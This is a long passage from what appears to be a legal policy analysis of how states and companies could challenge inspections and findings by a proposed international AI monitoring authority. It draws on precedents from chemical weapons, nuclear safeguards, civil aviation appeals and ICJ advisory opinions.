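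The rules suggest other reasons. A government that requests an inspection must name a site and hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies obtained it. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state is in a stronger position, and the accuser may face a review for abusing the process. A government has to take these risks itself, because the OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation, as its director-general reminded its Council in a statement (OPCW, 2025). Under the AI drafts, no single government has to make the accusation, because the AI authority's Council can propose an inspection itself.

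The response to Russia's suspected use of chemical weapons fits this pattern. In February 2026, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, complained that member states had issued statements and requested clarification but had not started a formal investigation. In March, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom made another formal request for clarification. Russia replied eight days later, within the convention's ten-day limit. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France wrote to the Council again in May. The procedure can continue with a report by experts and special sessions of the Council and of all the member states, but none of these steps obliges the accused state to admit inspectors.

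If the procedure stays unused, a first request will look like an extreme step. Partly for this reason, the Arms Control Association (2021), an American advocacy group, has urged member states to establish a precedent. Practical preparations have also lagged. By the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not named the points of entry that inspectors should use, and 107 had given the OPCW no information about radio frequencies. A government could use missing paperwork to delay an inspection without ever objecting to it, so an AI monitoring authority would be wise to collect visas, flight clearances and similar permissions when a state joins.

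Even without a right of appeal, a state can delay an inspection by weeks, as Syria did. In November 2016 the OPCW's Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes the first visit. Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement, citing security concerns, and the visit took place on 25 February. Greengarden suspects that the government could have used the time to move or hide evidence, though nobody has shown that it did.

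Two inspections in 2017 found nothing wrong at Barzah. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, France and Britain bombed the site. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. States that host AI data centres should worry that a clean report did not protect Barzah. A state that obstructs an inspection may gain time but lose the benefit of a clean result, because those who already suspect it will not believe that the site was clean all along.

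### Judges who must approve the entry

Other governments could vote on whether an inspection should happen, or a judge could decide whether to issue a warrant for it. The judge is less likely to be influenced by how popular the country is.

The best model for an international body is Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, the 1957 agreement under which the European Commission inspects civilian nuclear material in EU countries. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission must apply to the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order to enforce it. The President must decide within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission may issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. Once either has issued an order, the host state must make sure the inspectors get in.

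Under the article, the Commission must go to court if an operator refuses entry. The operator therefore does not need standing to bring a case, the money for a long one, or its government's support. However, the article does not list the grounds on which the President may refuse the Commission's request, so an operator cannot be sure whether the President would look closely at the Commission's evidence or only check that the inspection fell within its powers.

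If an AI treaty copied Article 81, the operator of the second data centre could refuse entry and get a ruling within three days. In practice, the authority would nearly always use the emergency procedure, because it could claim that any operator might delete files. The judge would then rule after the inspectors had been inside. That ruling would still be useful if the authority had to keep what it collected under seal until the judge approved the order, and destroy it if the judge refused. Article 81 contains no such rule, so the judge's refusal would come too late to protect the company's code.

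In the United States, domestic judges decide whether a chemical weapons inspection can go ahead without consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government must first ask the site's owner or operator to consent, and they may refuse without giving a reason. If they refuse a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant from a federal magistrate judge. It must show probable cause, meaning evidence that would lead a reasonable person to expect to find signs of a violation at the site. The warrant must also describe the place and the things the inspectors are looking for. For a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant, which is easier to get.

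Part X of the convention requires a state to give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights and searches, but the state may not use those obligations to conceal a breach. The treaty draft's article on challenge inspections makes no allowance for constitutional obligations. An American government that signed the treaty would still have to respect the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, because a treaty cannot override the constitution. Its judges and the authority might then give it conflicting orders.

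Suppose the second data centre is in Texas. Its owner, who may not be the company training the model, refuses consent. The government asks a magistrate for a warrant, normally without the owner or the company present, so neither can argue its case. The magistrate would want to know why the authority's staff suspect this building. If their suspicion rests on intelligence that another country will not share, the magistrate might well refuse the warrant. If the evidence is good enough, the magistrate could still limit the warrant to certain halls and records, which might keep the inspectors away from the clinic's files.

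A magistrate can decide within hours, so requiring a warrant need not make inspectors miss a 24-hour deadline. Some countries have ways to speed up the process. For example, Australia's chemical weapons law (Australian Government, 1994) allows warrants by telephone.

Unlike the convention, the 1998 American act also lets companies sue the United States for certain harms that international inspectors cause, including the taking of property. The organisation's immunity doesn't block such a claim, because it is against a government that has agreed to be sued. This is a more realistic remedy for a leaked trade secret than any review by the Council, but only for companies in countries that pass a similar law.

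The same act also lets the President deny outright a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. The convention lets states protect national security through managed access, but it does not let them refuse an inspection altogether, so using this power could put the United States in breach. A company with influence in Washington might still prefer asking the President to deny the request to relying on a warrant hearing that it cannot attend.

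### North Korea's refusal in 1993

A government that decides no available procedure will protect it can keep the inspectors out and accept the consequences. North Korea did this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

North Korea's inspection agreement with the agency took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. The agency's samples suggested several operations, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite pictures also showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that looked like stores for nuclear waste, and samples of that waste could have helped settle the question. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director-general, requested a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones,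 of both sites.

North Korea replied that the sites were ordinary military installations and that the agreement did not cover them. It also accused the agency of bias for relying on intelligence from the United States, its enemy. An independent reviewer could have examined both objections, since one concerned the agency's powers and the other the fairness of its evidence. But the decision lay with the agency's Board of Governors, a council of 35 states. On 25 February the Board gave North Korea one month to admit the inspectors. The agreement provided for arbitration, but it let the Board demand urgent action even if a dispute was pending, so a legal challenge would not have suspended the Board's demand.

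On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its inspection agreement by 28 votes to two and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea then negotiated with the United States and suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

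The two governments reached a wider deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and it did not have to settle the question of its past plutonium until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. The deal collapsed before that point, and the special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

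Refusal stopped inspections more effectively than any legal procedure in this section, but only a state could use it, and only if it would accept isolation and some risk of war. That risk would be greater under the AI drafts, because many states would treat a refusal as grounds for Protective Actions. An innocent host state would probably do better to let the inspectors in, even under an order it considered unlawful. A guilty one might still refuse, because a short delay could be enough. The company in the invented case needs about six days to finish its run, and North Korea held out for 20 months before it got its deal.

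## States: taking a ruling to court or arbitration

A government may obey an order it considers unlawful and still want a judge to overturn it, if only so that a finding of breach can't be used to justify sanctions later. Whether a judge can do so depends mainly on the treaty's dispute clause, which sets out how members settle disagreements about the treaty.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) needs consent from both governments to hear a case. States that ratify a treaty with a dispute clause consent in advance to the cases the clause covers. Without such a clause, a claimant must hope that the defendant will agree to the case. In September 2025 Mali tried to sue Algeria for allegedly destroying a Malian surveillance drone. The Court passed the application to Algeria, but the case cannot proceed unless Algeria consents, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International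 Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025).

### Why the authority could not be the defendant

Article 34 of the ICJ's Statute, the Court's founding rules, prevents states from suing an organisation there: "Only states may be parties in cases before the Court." This would apply even if an AI monitoring authority were willing to be sued. An AI treaty could not change this, because amending the Statute takes two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The same article does let an organisation send the Court information about a case between two states, so the judges could still hear the authority's side.

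A state can get round Article 34 by suing a member state for its own conduct inside the organisation. In 2008 Greece objected to what is now North Macedonia joining NATO, because the two countries disagreed over the name "Macedonia". A 1995 agreement between them restricted such objections and gave the ICJ jurisdiction. Greece argued that the case was really about a decision by NATO, which was not before the Court. The judges replied that they could assess Greece's conduct without assessing NATO's, and in December 2011 they found by 15 votes to one that Greece had broken the agreement. NATO's decision still stood, and the country joined only in 2020, after changing its name.

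The host state in the invented case could try something similar against the government that requested the inspection, if the treaty had a suitable dispute clause. It might win a declaration that the other government had abused its right to request inspections. The inspection order and the pause would stay in force, because a judgment binds only the parties to the case.

A company has to find a government willing to sue on its behalf, and the government of its owners' country may not be able to. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the ICJ held that Belgium could not sue Spain over harm to a company registered in Canada, although most of its shareholders were Belgian. A developer registered in one country and training its model in another would normally need one of those two governments to sue for it, wherever its investors lived.

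### Which governments accept the Court

A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in general, by declaring that it will answer any legal claim from another state that has made the same declaration. Iceland did so in February 2026, which brought the number of states with such declarations to 75, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2026).

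The United States, China and Russia do not accept the Court's general jurisdiction. The United States made a declaration accepting it in 1946 but announced its withdrawal in 1985, after the Court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. China's previous government also made a declaration in 1946, which the People's Republic refused to recognise in 1972. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made one. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that now accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

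The Court would have jurisdiction over an AI dispute between the three powers only if the AI treaty provided for it. Even then, a state might avoid the Court's jurisdiction, because a state can sometimes join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a particular provision. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lets any party take a dispute to the ICJ. China rejected that clause when it joined, and the United States insisted on consenting to each case separately. When Yugoslavia sued the United States under the convention over NATO's bombing in 1999, the Court removed the case from its list within five weeks because of the American reservation. The Soviet Union also had a reservation but gave it up in 1989, which allowed Ukraine to sue Russia two days after the invasion of February 2022. These cases may encourage other governments to make reservations to an AI treaty.

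States attach similar limits to their general declarations. After India shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft in 1999, Pakistan sued. India's declaration excludes disputes with other Commonwealth members, so the Court ruled in 2000 that it could not hear the case.

Negotiators can forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles, but they cannot stop a government from leaving later. In 2004 the United States lost an ICJ case about foreigners' access to their consulates, which Mexico had brought on behalf of Mexicans on death row. The next year it withdrew from the protocol that had given the Court jurisdiction over such disputes. A strict dispute clause in an AI treaty might therefore keep out the governments whose membership matters most.

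### Chemical weapons: a court if both sides agree

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers disputes between members and disputes between a member and the organisation (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*). The parties must consult each other and look for a peaceful solution. They may turn to the organisation's own bodies or, "by mutual consent", to the ICJ. The Executive Council may offer its help, call on the parties to start a settlement process of their choice and recommend a time limit. The conference of all members may give the matter to a new or existing body.

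None of this lets a state force a decision. Its opponent can refuse to go to court, and Article 34 bars disputes with the organisation from going there even if both sides agree. (The organisation may instead seek an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question.) The dispute-settlement article also leaves the rules on inspections and sanctions unchanged, so both can go ahead while a dispute is unresolved.

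Syria's case shows how little Article XIV offers an accused state. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. Syria denied the finding. There is little reason to think the investigators were wrong, but if they had been, the article would have entitled Syria only to consultations.

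The AI drafts left out the reference to the Court. Restoring it would do little for the host state in the invented case, because the government that requested the inspection would have to agree to be sued. A clause like this suits governments that already want to settle their dispute and disagree only about how to do it.

### Nuclear safeguards: arbitration, with a large exception

The IAEA signs a separate inspection agreement with each state, and most follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraphs 18 to 22 of the model cover urgent action, findings and disputes. A state may ask the agency's Board of Governors to consider any question about the agreement, and the Board must invite the state to take part in the discussion. If talks fail, either side may demand arbitration.

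Each side then appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chair. If a side has not appointed its arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chair, either side may ask the President of the ICJ to make the appointment. Any decision needs the support of two of the three arbitrators and binds both the state and the agency. Arbitration avoids the problem of Article 34 because a tribunal can hear a case against an organisation that has agreed to arbitrate.

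The exception covers the Board's most serious power. Under paragraph 19, the Board may find that the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. It can then report the state to the UN Security Council and take other measures, such as cutting off assistance. Paragraph 22 excludes both the finding and the measures from arbitration. The Board's decision is final, although the state first gets "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board.

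Nor does a pending arbitration suspend an urgent demand under paragraph 18, of the kind the Board made to North Korea in 1993.

Iran's case shows how much the exception can cover. On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, that Iran had breached its agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material. Iran might have argued that arbitrators could review the first finding, since paragraph 22 does not mention breaches as such. But the second finding was enough for a report to the Security Council, and arbitrators could not review it. A Board that wants to avoid review can therefore word its finding as a failure to verify. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. It had been preparing for much longer, and the vote gave it no legal authority, but the timing suggests that a procedure that takes 30 days to appoint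 an arbitrator could do little for a state in this position.

The exception is defensible because whether the agency has enough assurance is a judgement about risk, and arbitrators have no obvious standard for deciding how much doubt is too much. A mistaken ruling might also leave a state free to finish building a bomb. But the agency can find that it lacks assurance about a state that has broken no rule, and the state may have no way to prove that it has done nothing wrong.

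The AI drafts give the authority a close equivalent, the power to have chips switched off whenever its methods cannot give enough assurance. If an AI treaty copied the nuclear clause, arbitrators could probably decide whether the company's run counted as pre-training or post-training, because that question is about what the treaty means. But the Executive Council could make their answer irrelevant by finding that it could not tell what the chips were doing.

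No state is known to have used the arbitration clause in a safeguards agreement, so it is unclear how long such a case would take. Other arbitrations between states have varied widely in length. The Centre for International Law records that Rwanda began one against the United Kingdom in November 2025, over an agreement on asylum seekers, and that the hearing ended less than four months later. Ukraine began one against Russia in 2016, over rights in the Black Sea and nearby waters, and the tribunal issued its award in April 2026.

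### Civil aviation: an appeal to the Court

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets common rules for air travel. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets a state take an unresolved disagreement with another member to the organisation's Council, a body of governments. Council members may not vote on disputes they are party to. The AI drafts lack this safeguard. The losing state then has 60 days under Article 84 to appeal, either to arbitrators both sides accept or to the ICJ. (The convention names the ICJ's predecessor, but the ICJ's Statute transfers such cases to the ICJ.) Article 85 sets out how to appoint arbitrators if one of the states has not accepted the Court's Statute and the parties cannot agree on a tribunal.

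*The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025) describes the Chicago Convention as the only treaty in force that allows appeals to the ICJ. These appeals comply with Article 34 of the ICJ Statute, which allows only states to be parties, because they are brought against the other state in the dispute. ICAO does not have to defend its Council's decision.

Article 86 makes the result of an appeal final and binding. Under the same article, a Council decision on whether an airline is complying with the convention stays in force during an appeal unless the Council chooses otherwise. An appeal suspends any other Council decision.

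#### The appeals of 1972 and 2020

The first judgment on such an appeal followed a hijacking. In January 1971 hijackers forced an Indian airliner to land at Lahore in Pakistan and later blew it up. India closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft, which cut the direct route between West and East Pakistan. Pakistan complained to the Council. India objected that the Council had no jurisdiction because the convention was no longer in operation between the two countries. The Council disagreed, and India appealed. On 18 August 1972 the ICJ ruled against India by 14 votes to two. It reasoned that dispute clauses would be worthless if a state could defeat them by declaring the treaty suspended. By then East Pakistan had been independent, as Bangladesh, for eight months. The two governments dropped the case in 1976, without a ruling on whether India had been entitled to close its airspace.

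The Qatar case followed a similar course. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut relations with Qatar and barred its aircraft from their airspace. Qatar complained to the Council in October. The four states objected that the real dispute was over Qatar's alleged breach of other agreements, not aviation, and that Qatar had not tried to negotiate. The Council rejected their objections in June 2018 by 23 votes to four, with six abstentions. The four states appealed to the ICJ five days later and lost on every ground on 14 July 2020, according to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020).

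The Court held that a disagreement about the convention still counts as one even if it is part of a wider dispute. This would help any state that wanted an AI dispute heard, because its opponent could not stop the case merely by calling the training run a matter of national security. The Court also required a genuine attempt to negotiate, but it accepted Qatar's approaches within ICAO and did not insist on further talks that had no reasonable chance of success.

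The ICJ's ruling on the four states' complaint about unfair procedure is a worse precedent for anyone challenging an authority. The Court said its task was to decide whether the Council's decision was correct. Whether the Council had jurisdiction was an objective question of law, and the Council had answered it correctly, so alleged faults in the procedure did not help the four states. The Court also found that the procedure had not been fundamentally unjust. This approach makes sense for a legal question that judges can answer again for themselves, but it would make less sense for a finding about what happened inside a data centre, where a state that never saw the evidence against it may have been unable to correct a mistake.

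When the four governments reconciled with Qatar in January 2021, the airspace ban had lasted three and a half years and nobody had ruled on whether it was lawful. A state that wants delay can therefore gain a good deal from an appeal on jurisdiction, even if it loses. Iran lodged such an appeal against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom on 17 April 2025 (ICJ, 2025). Those four states had complained to the Council about the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board.

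#### Flight MH17

The Council first decided the substance of a dispute in 2025, as Pezzano points out in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (2026). The dispute concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Australia and the Netherlands complained to the Council in March 2022 that Russia had broken the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia walked out of the proceedings in June 2024 and called them a "farce", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17 downing* (2024). The Council held Russia responsible on 12 May 2025, as the Government of the Netherlands announced in *ICAO Council* (2025). It issued its written decision on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September.

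Russia argues that the Council had no power to decide the case, applied the wrong standard of proof, made serious procedural errors and ordered remedies beyond its powers. It also denies that the shooting can be attributed to Russia. Its main legal argument rests on Article 89, under which the convention does not affect states' "freedom of action" in a war. Pezzano replies that an aggressor should not benefit from this exception, but concedes that the point would be hard to apply here because no authoritative body has found that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. If an AI treaty had an exception for war or national emergency, states could make the same argument about any military training run.

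How closely the Court examines the evidence may matter more for an AI authority. The Council relied on a criminal investigation and a safety report in which the Netherlands, one of the two complaining states, had taken part. Foysal expects the judges to re-examine both the facts and the law, because the Council gave reasons this time, unlike in the earlier cases. But he thinks they should defer somewhat to the Council on evidence, or the first stage will become a mere "warm-up exercise". He adds that courts often defer to administrators, so it does not matter much that the Council is not a court.

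That argument is weaker for an AI authority's Executive Council. The Council's evidence would often come from the intelligence services of the government making the accusation, and its members would vote as governments. Judges might reasonably defer to the authority's engineers on how to read a power log, but if they also deferred to the Council's vote on whether the log proved a breach, the appeal would be of little use to the accused state. Russia has made its own position harder by leaving the proceedings before they ended. A host state that expected to lose before the Council would still be wise to stay and put its evidence on the record.

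The appeal was still pending in early December 2026. According to the Centre for International Law, the Court had given Russia until 29 June 2026 to file its written case, and Australia and the Netherlands have until 29 January 2027 to answer. Four days before Russia's deadline, the head of its foreign ministry's legal department said Russia would file soon, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). On 5 November the ministry's spokeswoman said the case had reached the merits and the Council's decision was frozen, as reported in Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Russian state, but the claim about the freeze fits Article 86. A judgment before 2028 seems unlikely. The finding against Russia took more than three years to obtain and will probably have no legal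 effect for at least another two.

### Overturning a finding of breach by an AI authority

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear safeguards | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a state force a binding decision? | No | Yes, with an exception | Yes |
| Who decides? | Whomever both sides choose | Three arbitrators | The ICJ or arbitrators |
| Who is the opponent? | Another state, if the case goes to the ICJ | The agency itself | The other state in the dispute |
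| Can a state overturn the most serious findings? | Only if its opponent agrees to a binding process | No, if the finding is that the agency cannot verify | Yes |
| Does a challenge suspend the decision? | No | Not an urgent demand | Yes, except on an airline's compliance |

Of the three designs, only the aviation one would give a state a real chance of overturning a finding of breach. In the invented case, if another government accused the host state of a breach and the Executive Council agreed, the host state could bring an appeal against that government. The Court could then decide for itself whether the company had started from an older model.

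Suing the accusing state would not work for every ruling, because the AI authority could also act on its own staff's suspicions, as it did when it paused the company's run. There would then be no accusing state, and Article 34 would rule out suing the authority. The treaty could require a state that voted for the decision to defend it, but a government with little interest in the case might defend it badly. It would be better to borrow the nuclear procedure and let arbitrators hear the host state's case against the authority itself. The treaty would have to drop that procedure's exception for the most serious findings.

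An AI treaty should not copy the aviation rule on suspension unchanged. The Qatar appeal lasted two years, long enough for the company to complete its twelve-day run about sixty times. The exception for airlines suggests a sensible alternative, in which a pause or an inspection order could stay in force during an appeal, while sanctions and any demand that the state give up its chips would be suspended. The treaty would also have to forbid Protective Actions during the appeal. They do not depend on a finding, so suspending the finding alone would not protect the host state.

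A state that needs a faster remedy can ask the ICJ for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect its rights until judgment. In March 1999 Germany asked the Court to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The Court issued the order within about a day, but Arizona executed him anyway. A similar request might reach the judges before inspectors reached the data centre, but the order would bind only the government that had asked for the inspection.

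The host state would also have to show that the right it claimed was at least plausible. In September 2025 the Court refused to stop France from selling a confiscated building in Paris that Equatorial Guinea wanted back. The treaty Equatorial Guinea relied on only required France to give "priority consideration" to returning such property, as the Centre for International Law reports, so Equatorial Guinea had no plausible right to the building. A host state would have the same difficulty claiming a right to train under the November agreement, because the agreement does not limit the reasons for which American and Chinese inspectors can withhold permission for a run.

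States outside the Executive Council, or in a minority on it, have the most to gain from an appeal. The United States and China would have little use for one because of their vetoes under the November agreement, and they are the two governments that would have to agree to add it.

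## Asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion

The International Court of Justice can also answer a legal question without hearing a case between states. Its answer, called an advisory opinion, does not normally bind anyone, but the question can concern an organisation's own decision, which Article 34 keeps out of ordinary cases. Only international bodies may request an opinion. *Lawmaking through Advisory Opinions* explains that the procedure is for bodies that cannot be parties to a case, because it should not replace lawsuits.

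### Who may ask

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly and the Security Council ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. Other UN organs and the specialised agencies (independent organisations linked to the UN by agreement) need the General Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". In all, five UN organs and 16 agencies may ask, according to *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure*.

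A new AI monitoring authority would have to join that list. Organizations usually do this through an agreement with the UN, which the General Assembly must approve. In December 1946, the Assembly approved an agreement with the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards. That agreement lets the ILO ask the Court about anything within its activities except its relations with the UN and other agencies. The ILO does not need the Assembly's permission for each request and only has to inform the UN's Economic and Social Council.

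The OPCW has a weaker right to request opinions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its conference and its Executive Council ask for them only with the General Assembly's authorisation, and under the OPCW's agreement with the UN, every request goes to the Assembly for a decision. An AI authority on this model would need two votes, one among its own members and one in the General Assembly. The two MIRI texts don't mention the Court, so they give the authority no right to request an opinion.

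### The right-to-strike request

The ILO's latest request shows how the procedure works. Its Governing Body has 56 members: 28 governments, 14 employers' representatives and 14 workers' representatives. Employers and workers had argued for more than 30 years about whether a 1948 convention on freedom of association, which does not mention strikes, protects the right to strike. In July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to refer the dispute to the Court, and 36 governments eventually supported the request.

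The employers tried to keep the request off the agenda but failed, because the ILO's constitution requires a special meeting of the Governing Body if 16 of its members ask for one in writing. However, a minority can only force a meeting. The ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023) explains that the Governing Body needs consensus or a majority vote to send a question to the Court.

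The vote on 10 November 2023 was 33 to 21, with two abstentions, according to the International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023). China, Russia and five other governments sided with the employers, The Geneva Observer reported in *Seized by the ILO, the International Court of Justice Will Rule*.

The majority also decided what to ask. The workers had proposed a second question, whether the ILO's Committee of Experts had the power to find a right to strike in the convention and define its limits. The Court would then have had to review the organisation's own conduct, which the employers had disputed for decades, but the final resolution left the question out. A state in dispute with an AI authority could likewise win a vote to consult the Court without getting its own question asked.

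#### From request to opinion

The Court describes the next steps in a guide also called *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023). The Court notifies all states entitled to appear before it and identifies the states and organisations likely to have useful information. The body that requested the opinion sends the Court a dossier of relevant documents, which the Court posts on its website. Participants file written statements and may then be allowed to comment on each other's. The Court usually holds public hearings before it deliberates.

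In the strike case, written statements were due by May 2024 and comments by September 2024. The hearings took place more than a year later, in October 2025. States do not have to take part, and they can withdraw what they have filed. The United States filed a statement and comments but withdrew both a month before the hearings.

Private bodies normally cannot take part in these proceedings. An international non-governmental organisation may submit a written statement, which states may cite, but the Court does not add it to the case file. The Court made an exception in the ILO's case, inviting six organisations, including the International Organisation of Employers, because employers and workers help run the ILO.

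In its advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, delivered on 21 May 2026, the Court found by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. One participant had argued that the judges should not settle a dispute between employers and workers without the consent of both. The Court can decline a request only for "compelling reasons", and it found none. It added that the ILO did not have to exhaust its internal procedures before requesting an opinion.

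In reaching that view, the judges gave "great weight" to what the ILO's supervisory bodies had said over the years, although they stressed that they did not have to follow it. Similar deference could hurt a state challenging an AI authority's settled reading of its treaty. The state could reply that the Court has mainly deferred to independent experts, whereas the authority's Executive Council would consist of governments.

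The Court did not decide what the right to strike covers or when governments may restrict it, so employers and workers can still argue about both. The ILO expected its Governing Body to consider any follow-up in November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). The Governing Body re-elected Gilbert Houngbo, the director-general who had sent the request, at its session that month. He has promised to strengthen the ILO's supervisory work, according to Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026).

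#### How long an opinion takes

The ILO asked for an urgent answer but waited 30 months. The Court took between seven months and more than three years to answer the other requests in the table. It can move faster. In 1988 it answered a question about the UN's headquarters agreement with the United States in under two months.

| Subject | Who asked | Vote to ask | Court's answer | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
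| Seats on a maritime safety committee | Maritime organisation | January 1959 | June 1960 | 17 |
| Paying for UN peace operations | UN General Assembly | December 1961 | July 1962 | 7 |
| Legality of using nuclear weapons | World Health Organization | May 1993 | July 1996 (refused) | 38 |
| A UN expert's immunity | UN Economic and Social Council | August 1998 | April 1999 | 9 |
| A dismissed employee's award | Agricultural development fund | April 2010 | February 2012 | 21 |
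| States' duties on climate change | UN General Assembly | March 2023 | July 2025 | 28 |
| Right to strike | ILO | November 2023 | May 2026 | 30 |
| Israel's duties towards UN agencies | UN General Assembly | December 2024 | October 2025 | 10 |

The Court's predecessor was generally quicker. It answered six questions about the ILO between 1922 and 1932, and the quickest answer took 24 days by the ILO's count. The company in the invented case would need half that time for its entire training run.

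### What an opinion does to a decision

An advisory opinion does not cancel a decision by itself. The organisation has to act on it, as the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (now the International Maritime Organization) did after the Court's 1960 opinion went against it.

The treaty of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization provided for a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 states, including at least eight of the "largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the organisation's Assembly left both out when it elected the first committee in January 1959. Other shipping nations argued that the two countries did not really own these fleets, since most of the ships belonged to foreigners who had registered them there. Four days after the election, the Assembly agreed to ask the Court whether the committee was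 lawful. The judges answered by nine votes to five that it was not, because "largest" referred to registered tonnage.

The committee continued to exist until April 1961, when the Assembly met again, dissolved it and set up a new one that included Liberia and Panama. The two states had waited more than two years for their seats. The Assembly also confirmed everything the unlawful committee had done in the meantime.

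An AI authority could respond in the same way. If the Court advised that the authority had no power to pause a run merely because it suspected a breach, the Council could change its practice in future cases but still confirm the pause already in force. The company's run would then stay paused even though the Court had agreed with the host state.

#### Certain Expenses

A majority can also ask for an opinion to strengthen its position against states that disagree. In 1961 the UN was running short of money because the Soviet Union, France and other members refused to pay for its peace operations in the Congo, the Middle East or both. They argued that the General Assembly had no power to charge them. The Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which members must share.

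In July 1962 the Court said they were, again by nine votes to five. It noted that the UN has no procedure for testing the validity of its organs' acts, so each organ must at first judge its own powers. If the UN takes action that is appropriate for one of its stated purposes, the Court presumes that the UN has the power to take it.

That presumption would make it hard to challenge an AI authority, because the authority's purpose would be to prevent a catastrophe and almost any pause or inspection could look appropriate for that purpose. A challenger would do best to rely on a specific limit in the treaty, as Liberia and Panama did, rather than claim generally that the authority had exceeded its powers.

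The General Assembly accepted the opinion by 76 votes to 17, but the Soviet Union and France still did not pay. Under the Charter, a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, and the United States threatened to enforce this rule. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly held almost no votes in its 1964 session, and in August 1965 the United States dropped the threat. Although the Court had agreed with the majority, the majority was not willing to enforce the opinion against two permanent members of the Security Council.

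#### The refusal of 1996

The Court will not answer an agency's question about matters outside that agency's work. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, including WHO's constitution. The International Court of Justice (1996) declined to answer, by 11 votes to three, because it saw too little connection between the question and WHO's functions. WHO deals with the health effects of nuclear weapons, which are the same whether or not a state uses the weapons lawfully. As of 2023, this was the only request for an advisory opinion that the Court had refused, according to the ILO.

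The General Assembly had asked a similar question in December 1994. The Court answered the Assembly on the same day that it refused WHO's request, since the Assembly may ask about any legal question.

An AI authority could safely ask about its own pauses and inspection orders. Asking whether one state could lawfully bomb another's data centre would be riskier, because the Court might find that the question fell outside the authority's work. However, the MIRI texts require the Council to review such Protective Actions, which would help the authority show that the question was within its work.

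### Making an opinion binding

The body that asked for an opinion is free to ignore it, unless another agreement says otherwise. The best-known agreement that does so is the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities. Under Section 30, if the UN and a member state disagree about the convention, "a request shall be made" for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as "decisive".

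The UN used this section in the case of Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to it on the independence of judges. After a magazine quoted his criticism of Malaysia's courts in 1995, companies filed four defamation suits against him there, claiming a total of 112 million dollars. The UN Secretary-General certified that he had spoken in his official role and was therefore immune, but the Malaysian courts did not treat this certification as final. The Economic and Social Council asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion in August 1998.

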